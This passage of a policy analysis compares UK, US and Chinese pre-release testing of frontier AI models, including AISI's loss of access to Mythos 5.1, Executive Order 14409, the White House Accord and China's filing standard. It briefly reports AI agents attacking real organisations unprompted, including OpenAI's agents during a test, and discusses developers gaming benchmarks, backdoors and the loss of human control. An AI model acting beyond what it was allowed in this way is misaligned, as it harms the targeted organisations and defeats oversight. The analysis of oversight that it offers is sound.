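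Four days after the order, a British minister assured peers that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This fairly described AISI's standing with Anthropic but offered little reassurance about the American government, whose approach Chatham House called "volatile" in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

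On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model. It added, in a passage quoted in enikos.gr's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ*, that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad.

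A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. He argued that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

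His argument is reasonable if the missing model closely resembles one that AISI has already tested. But AISI found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on industrial systems that the earlier one had failed, so a small change in version number is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities have changed.

One possible explanation, which Politico published on 24 September, is that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes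 out".

The security reason makes sense, since a model that can find unknown flaws in American software becomes more dangerous as more people have access to it. The claim about long-standing policy is harder to assess. AISI had received Mythos Preview in the spring and GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, and both cases fit the official's description only if American agencies had finished with the models first.

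On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day Narayan told Parliament that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with the developers and Washington over several weeks to "retain" access, at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than the one from Anthropic.

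### What remains unconfirmed

The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed sources. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The story is probably accurate because it has sources in both governments. The reversal is less well supported. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered questions about it.

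It is also uncertain whether the request was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. The timing and Anthropic's reference to US organisations both suggest that it was, but the company declined to comment on Politico's story.

It is also unclear how long the interruption lasted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement more than three weeks before the first report, so the gap for that model was at least forty days.

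The only model Narayan named was Google's, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement did not establish that either company had resumed sharing. OpenAI evidently did resume, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

### The letter of 29 November

At the end of November, AISI's directors sent Andy Burnham a more general warning in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Downing Street published the four-page letter the next day, and Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee.

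The directors' main concern was that AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If models could eventually do all of this work, each generation might produce a more capable successor without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing significant harm, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times also quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and the warning that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

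AISI is well placed to judge safety techniques, having spent three years attacking the safeguards of leading models and found a way past every one. Its published work offers less support for its judgement about self-improvement. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked the Prime Minister's warning to AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling ever faster. That finding is evidence of rapid progress at hacking. It bears only indirectly on whether models can do AI research by themselves, and the companies developing the models hold the most direct evidence on that question.

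A study of Anthropic by METR shows how hard that evidence is to use. METR's staff, who had extensive access to the company, concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had redacted so much of the public version that outsiders could not judge the study's rigour. They also pointed out that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities, which could explain much of the gain.

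Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, recounts this argument and warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to restrict useful research. The author still supports laws to keep humans in control of how companies develop AI. The two sides disagree mostly about how close the danger is, and AISI's phrase "highly uncertain" fairly describes the evidence on that.

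### Whether goodwill is enough

The voluntary system's clearest advantage is speed. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and two years later Ritchie was still urging the party to deliver it in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In the meantime, AISI tested several generations of models. A statute would also have to define which models it covers and what counts as adequate access, and Parliament would struggle to update those definitions as quickly as the technology changes. Critics can answer that a voluntary arrangement can also end without legislation. Britain learned of its exclusion from Mythos 5.1 after the decision had been made, and it had no right of appeal.

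Defenders also argue that developers are more candid with researchers who cannot fine them. A company's lawyers might withhold material such as Anthropic's unfinished models and classifier data from a regulator unless the law specifically required it. On the other hand, AISI needs access to developers' next models, which gives it a motive to be tactful about their current ones. Its record is reassuring so far. It published an unflattering study of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in September, and OpenAI still supplied GPT-6.2 Astra for testing in November. But outsiders can see only the results that AISI publishes, not which requests developers refused.

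The need for expertise is a weaker argument for keeping access voluntary, because Parliament could give AISI's specialists a legal right to inspect models. AISI's tests are valuable because of these specialists, and a legal right would achieve little without them. That is a good reason to fund AISI well, whatever its legal powers.

The argument against testing by agreement is that a government should not need a company's permission to check a product that could endanger the public. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This would give the government leverage over a developer that wants to sell in Britain without being tested there.

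But such a law would probably not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering the model outside the United States, so a condition on British sales would not have applied. If the US government insisted on going first, a company might choose not to release its model in Britain, which could then neither use the model nor test it.

Supporters of legislation reply that the reported request left OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between breaking a voluntary promise to AISI and displeasing the White House, and that such a promise is easy to break. They argue that a legal duty, backed by the threat of losing British customers, would give a company a stronger reason to ask Washington for an exemption. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company values the British market, and no developer is likely to value it above relations with its own government. A statute would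 therefore help more in an ordinary disagreement with a company than in a dispute like that of 2026.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less reliant on early access. Several other national institutes, and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. AISI could build on this by setting requirements for British firms that test AI, which the national accreditation service would certify, and by researching ways to verify developers' claims. This would take AISI beyond its current remit, as they acknowledge, and make the institute harder to ignore. But the firms would need permission from the same developers to test an unreleased model, and Britain could not use better software to learn what a model can do without access to that model.

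## United States: classified cyber tests and voluntary early access

Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government can see their models without another country's cooperation, but it needs the companies' consent. Its main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot impose new duties on private companies unless a statute gives the president that power. Trump cited no particular statute in this order.

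*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mostly with the government's own defences. In it, Trump told agencies to prioritise defending their networks, hire more cyber specialists and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches. Section 3 covers model testing.

### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 gave the job of setting up the tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

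Trump left "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to cover both, which seems the natural reading.

A developer first asks the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and security rules protect the developer's intellectual property during this period. The government and the developer together choose the partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local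 utilities as operators that might need such models.

Participation is optional for developers. The agencies "shall" build the framework, which developers "would be able to" use. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a single afternoon's access would comply. The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that press accounts wrongly described a 30-day review before public release. The order doesn't set a timetable for the partners' early access or define a trusted partner. It also doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a model dangerous. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security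 Concerns*, had reported in May that the order would postpone that question.

The order leaves room for favouritism in choosing the partners. The law firm A&O Shearman has already advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. A security firm or utility that officials pass over has no published criteria to cite in a complaint, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Just Security also warns that a powerful model could remain available only to officials and favoured firms indefinitely, which would benefit the largest developers. That is less likely, because the order gives officials no power to keep it restricted, and a company that has paid for a training run usually wants to sell widely.

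### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, had phoned the president to object, reportedly arguing that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites another reason, reported by Politico, which was that the best-known chief executives couldn't attend.

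The framework in the draft was voluntary, although Trump also called the draft a "blocker", as though it would have let officials hold up a release. Tech Policy Press reported that the leaked text made the scheme voluntary. The full copy that Gizmodo published confirms this, and its clause against licensing matches the one in the signed order word for word. The demand for compulsory testing came from outside the government, from Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies, who had urged the president to require it days before the cancelled ceremony.

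Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the draft and the signed order are nearly identical. The important change is to how long the government may have a covered model before its release to trusted partners, which the draft set at up to 90 days. The signed order also requires the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whereas the draft named only the director.

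AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so a 30-day window is generous by current standards for measuring what a model can do. It is short for repairing the flaws that a model finds in banks and power companies, and the cut from 90 days probably matters there. The law firm Jones Walker goes too far in calling the cut "a tell". It argues that losing two-thirds of the time would be a real sacrifice if the review did serious safety work, and that the administration made the cut because people saw the window as harmful to competitiveness.

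A shorter window also reduces the workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that NIST's testing centre had enough staff for the draft's longer window, and cited a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Officials could have had all six to test at once under a 90-day window, compared with an average of two under a 30-day window.

### Why the tests cover only hacking

Trump gave no reason in the order for leaving out other dangers. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking skills two months earlier. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had since taken an "outsized" role in AI policy, which may explain why his department runs the clearinghouse.

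Early access is also more useful against hacking than against most other dangers. If a new model finds a security flaw in a bank's software, the bank can patch it before criminals get the same model, so the public benefits even though officials cannot stop the release. Hospitals can do much less with a month's notice that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements under which CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, would test frontier models before deployment. The centre's partners include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The centre has also studied whether hostile actors could use models to develop chemical or biological weapons, and whether they could corrupt the data used to train American systems.

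The order does not cancel those agreements. But the new framework would not cover a model with alarming biological skills and ordinary hacking skills. The benchmark also measures a model's capability to carry out attacks, not its propensity to do so. In some of the most worrying events of the summer, agents attacked real organisations when nobody had told them to, and a model just below the threshold could still do the same.

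A White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as voluntary assessments of a model's offensive abilities and reports that officials were still discussing the next steps. The government did not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether the agencies filled the gaps in the order. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that there were still no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

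### A secret standard with one judge

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. Developers could train their models to do well on published tasks, or to do badly to avoid being covered. Tasks based on real attack methods could also teach criminals those methods. These reasons apply much less to general information, such as how many models the NSA has assessed or how it chose the threshold.

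Secrecy also hides mistakes. When AISI misconfigured a router in its hardest cyber test, it disclosed the error, and readers could take it into account. If the NSA made a similar mistake, only the NSA, the agencies it consults and perhaps the developer, which sees the assessments only "as appropriate", could notice. If a benchmark's threshold were too high, a dangerous model could be released without the early access that the order provides for, and the public might never learn why.

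The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their long-term government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

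The proposal would let more experts check for technical errors. But the Department of War funds these centres and also includes the NSA, so the centres would be less independent of the agency whose work they would check than of the developers. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The delay would be shorter if the centres reviewed the benchmark before any model arrived, instead of rechecking each result within the 30 days.

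Its other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform. This would be cheap and reveal no secrets about the tests. It would also give organisations some basis for challenging a decision not to select them.

### Consent and pressure

Neither proposal would help with a developer that chooses not to take part. According to Jones Walker, the framework resembles oversight but lacks "the ability to say no". A company can decline to ask whether its model is covered, in which case the 30 days never begin. It can also take part, hear that its model is dangerous and release it anyway.

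The administration sees this as a strength because the review can neither stop nor delay a release. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating with the government. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic appears to have complied with the reported White House request to delay British testing.

This kind of cooperation also depends on pressure. The clause against licensing limits only what Section 3 authorises, not the government's other powers. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models. Both episodes give developers reason to consider how the government might respond if they decline a voluntary test.

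Frazier and Rozenshtein cite this kind of improvisation as an argument for the order. They write that without a settled procedure, officials get access through back channels on terms that vary from case to case. Former White House adviser Dean Ball calls this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". A published order improves on this, but it leaves the back channels open, and companies with little at stake in Washington, such as foreign developers of open-weight models, have the least reason to use the formal procedure.

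### CAISSI falls silent

CAISSI is the obvious civilian body to provide a second opinion, but it spent most of 2026 without stable leadership. In April a new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while keeping that job. In early November the centre still had no permanent head.

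Until the autumn it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name fits an executive order of 29 September in which Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), 53 per cent of respondents preferred the old term and 9 per cent preferred the new one.

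More seriously, the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its public reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently brought the centre's staff under one of its offices through an informal reporting arrangement. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the arrangement is less certain than the vacancy or the halt in publication.

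Critics of the reported arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The centre's budget is only about $10 million a year, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more funding and support. Both views may be right. Reporting privately to the White House could give the centre influence over decisions, but the public would be unable to tell whether officials had followed its advice or softened it.

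The halt came the same summer the NSA's classified process began. Americans who want a government assessment of the newest American models' capabilities must now rely largely on what the UK's AISI publishes.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has worked with CAISSI, did not sign. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

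The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
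3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord is broader in scope than the executive order. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it applies during training, when some of the summer's incidents began.

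The Accord's language is softer than the list suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which opens with "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In legal drafting, "shall" imposes a duty, "should" gives advice and "believe" only reports an opinion. The signatories also "believe" that the controls and audits are critical to a safe future. Their firmest words end that sentence, where they add that their companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The public can hold that promise against a company that never appoints an auditor, but breaking it carries no legal penalty. On legislation, the signatories say only that it "may make sense" to codify the steps as the technology develops.

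The outside audit is potentially the most useful layer but the least defined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The Associated Press pointed out that companies can limit what an outside evaluator sees or stop using the evaluator. The auditor also assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

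The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which could close some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A standard set by a regulator would carry less antitrust risk.

President Biden brokered similar voluntary commitments with leading companies in July and September 2023. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the new terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Trump administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance.

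Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit group that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has left if companies rely on internal teams and hired evaluators. One answer, given by the British government, is that some tests need knowledge only a state has. Another is that a government, unlike a hired evaluator, doesn't depend on the developer for future business.

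### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the Accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Department of War and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Sacks, whose phone call helped stop the May signing, is an outside participant.

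The White House has not released details of the Force's powers, but The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained a copy of its charter. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relays their reports that the Force will study threats to areas such as biosafety, water, energy and finance, and recommend changes to the law. The Force may consider requiring AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and cases where someone bypasses a model's safeguards. Its report is due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will cover standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation.

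Kupor has suggested that the Force may want more than self-policing. He said in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He discussed one arrangement in which independent auditors would report to a company's board, and the government could verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He rejected a general slowdown because other countries would keep developing the technology. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to financial regulators' risk-management models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

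Congress gave bank regulators the power to demand a bank's records and punish it for breaking the rules. The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) observed in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Kupor pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, but these mostly apply after harm occurs. A general right to inspect a developer's controls before release would probably need new legislation, such as the bills now before Congress.

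## China: registration and security assessment before public release

In China, a company must assess the safety of a generative AI service (one that produces text, images, audio or video) and file with the state before offering it to the public. This requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several central government agencies issued in July 2023. It applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any public chatbot. Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, starting at its provincial office.

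The tests are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommended one, but it was written to support the filing process, so a provider that ignores it takes a considerable risk. The drafting organisations included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several universities, and companies that have to pass the tests, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The companies' involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave them a chance to keep the pass marks low enough for them to meet.

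### Samples and pass marks

An assessor examines the training data, the model's answers and the protections around the service. The checks on data begin before the provider collects any. It must take a random sample from each website or dataset it plans to use, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It repeats the check after collection, then filters everything that remains. The assessor then applies these tests:

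| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people and separately by software | 1,000 questions for each check | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
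| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 90 per cent mark is a requirement in the main text of the standard. The sample sizes and the other marks in the table come from an appendix labelled "for reference".

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's raw output, before filtering, so a provider cannot reach it by adding a list of banned words to an unsafe model. Providers must also maintain such a list, with at least 10,000 keywords, and update it weekly.

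A score of 90 per cent on 1,000 randomly chosen questions estimates the model's true rate on the full question bank to within about two percentage points. AISI's cyber tests are far less precise because each has only ten attempts, but an attack on a simulated network can take many hours, while a chatbot answers a question in seconds.

The precision is of limited use because the score is an average. The smallest permitted bank has 2,000 questions, and as few as 50 of them may concern a particular political or discrimination risk. A model that answered all 50 unacceptably would lose about 2.5 percentage points. It could fail every question on four such topics and still score about 90 per cent if its other answers were acceptable. A 10 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for tasteless jokes, but a model that gave usable weapons instructions one time in ten would be very dangerous.

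A provider that assesses its own service also knows the questions in advance. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to train a model, but it makes the assessment less reliable. A regulator can reduce this problem by testing the model with its own questions.

### What the questions look for

The assessor judges answers against a list of 31 risks. The first eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power, promoting separatism, harming the national image and spreading pornography or false information. Nine more concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as defamation, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

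The test of questions that a model should answer limits how far a provider can make it refuse political questions. The test must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss these subjects while staying within what is permitted.

Much of the rest of the standard covers data protection. Providers need people's consent to train on their personal information, with separate consent for sensitive information. They must give users an easy way to stop the service from training on what they type, for example in four clicks. They must also check the model regularly for backdoors (hidden ways to make it misbehave) and monitor for attempts to steal data through its inputs. These security measures protect the service from attackers, but they don't test how well the model could carry out cyberattacks on others.

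The list of 31 risks does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An assessor might fail an answer that explained how to make a pathogen, since the list includes promoting terrorism, endangering national security and any other content that Chinese law prohibits, but assessors are not required to ask about pathogens. Asking 1,000 questions would also reveal little about whether an agent breaks into computers during an ordinary task. A model as skilled at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview could pass without anyone measuring that skill.

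### Severe risks in the Governance Framework

Chinese experts have nonetheless been thinking about these dangers. On 15 September 2025, TC260, the committee behind the standard, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a revision of the 2024 version. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the new version covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, introduces a scheme for grading risks, and keeps the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version adds detail on managing risks throughout a system's life.

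The framework's first version had already mentioned an extreme scenario in which an AI became self-aware and escaped human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Geopolitechs attributes the quick revision to the arrival of AI agents and of small open-source models that more people could run.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave a broader reason in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, Wang wrote that the core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap". The Framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Someone named Wang Yingchun is also among the main drafters of the standard. If this is the same person,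 at least one drafter took loss of control seriously, even though the standard's test has no questions about it.

The mismatch arose partly because the authorities issued the standard in April 2025, five months before the new Framework. But the Framework is guidance, and the published filing tests do not yet include the severe risks that TC260 described, so a provider can file a service without testing it for them.

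Emergency planning has made only a small difference. Providers must have emergency measures for their models and promptly address safety problems they find while the service is running. An assessor checks that the measures and records exist, but the standard does not specify which emergencies a provider should prepare for. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not set tests for dangerous capabilities either.

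Officials have a practical as well as a political reason to begin with content. An internet regulator already employs people who can recognise a forbidden answer, and they can check a chatbot by typing questions into it. Testing for hacking or biological skill requires specialists and, in AISI's experience, months of preparation. Chinese regulators could reasonably start with content tests, as long as they later add tests for these skills.

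### Internal use and open weights

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research and development or companies' use of models they don't offer to the public. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and let its own staff use it for months without filing. If its agents attacked another company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the attack would happen before the developer had to file.

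It is unclear whether the rules cover publishing model weights, because the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, "etc.". A company that downloads the weights and runs a public chatbot on them is clearly a provider and has to file. The rules don't reach a criminal who runs the weights privately or a user abroad.

Many Chinese developers both run a chatbot and publish weights, so a version of the published model may well have passed the assessment. Because the 90 per cent test applies to raw output, some of the safety training will be in the published weights. Users can remove that training, however, and the keyword filters and monitoring staff stay with the provider. Providers of models that run on a phone or laptop must include a security module and send it updates, but someone who downloads only the weights gets neither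 the module nor the updates.

This omission is serious because China's open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The filing system controls what Chinese users see in domestic apps much more effectively than what people abroad can do with Chinese models.

### What developers disclose

The Interim Measures let inspectors require a provider to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling that data, and how its algorithms work. The security assessment also relies on contracts, training logs and audit records that American or British officials would normally see only if a developer agreed.

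Providers have to disclose much less to the public. A provider must display what its service is suitable for, its limitations, what personal information it collects and a summary of the models and algorithms it uses. It "should" also disclose which underlying model it has built on. The standard does not require a provider to publish its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether a service scored 91 or 99 per cent, or which questions it failed.

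Chinese providers must also reassess a model after an important update, which AISI cannot require developers to do. However, the providers do the reassessment themselves, and the standard does not define "important update".

### How well the system works

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard and doubts that companies will follow all of it. CSET considers the stricter measures hard to enforce, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. Its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* adds that TC260 has become less transparent. For example, the authorities issued this standard on 25 April 2025 but did not upload it until 30 June.

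CSET's doubt is more persuasive for the consent rule on personal data than for the question tests. The CAC can easily repeat a question test, and a provider that fails embarrassingly risks losing its service. Officials would find it much harder to verify that a company had consent for every item of personal data in a large training set. Companies probably comply best with the requirements the Party cares about most, because those are also the easiest to check.

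Supporters of compulsory testing can fairly cite China as evidence that it need not stop companies from building advanced models, since Chinese developers have continued to release them under these rules. China is weaker evidence that such testing improves safety, because a legal power to test before release protects people only from the dangers officials choose to test for, and the published tests mostly omit AISI's main concerns. Chinese officials have an advantage if they want to change this, because they could add a hacking test to the existing filing process. They would need people able to run it, and would still have to deal with internal use and open weights.

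### The channel with the United States

China has also begun to discuss these dangers with the United States, its main competitor. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the aim was partly to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first session was held in September during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

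Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a statement from China's foreign ministry, which said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to write "artificial intelligence".

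Both governments later confirmed 27 November for the next session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Xi called for coordination against its safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Their conversation fulfils the September promise only if talks at a summit count as a session of the dialogue.

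Bessent said after the talks that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so the claim depends on his account.

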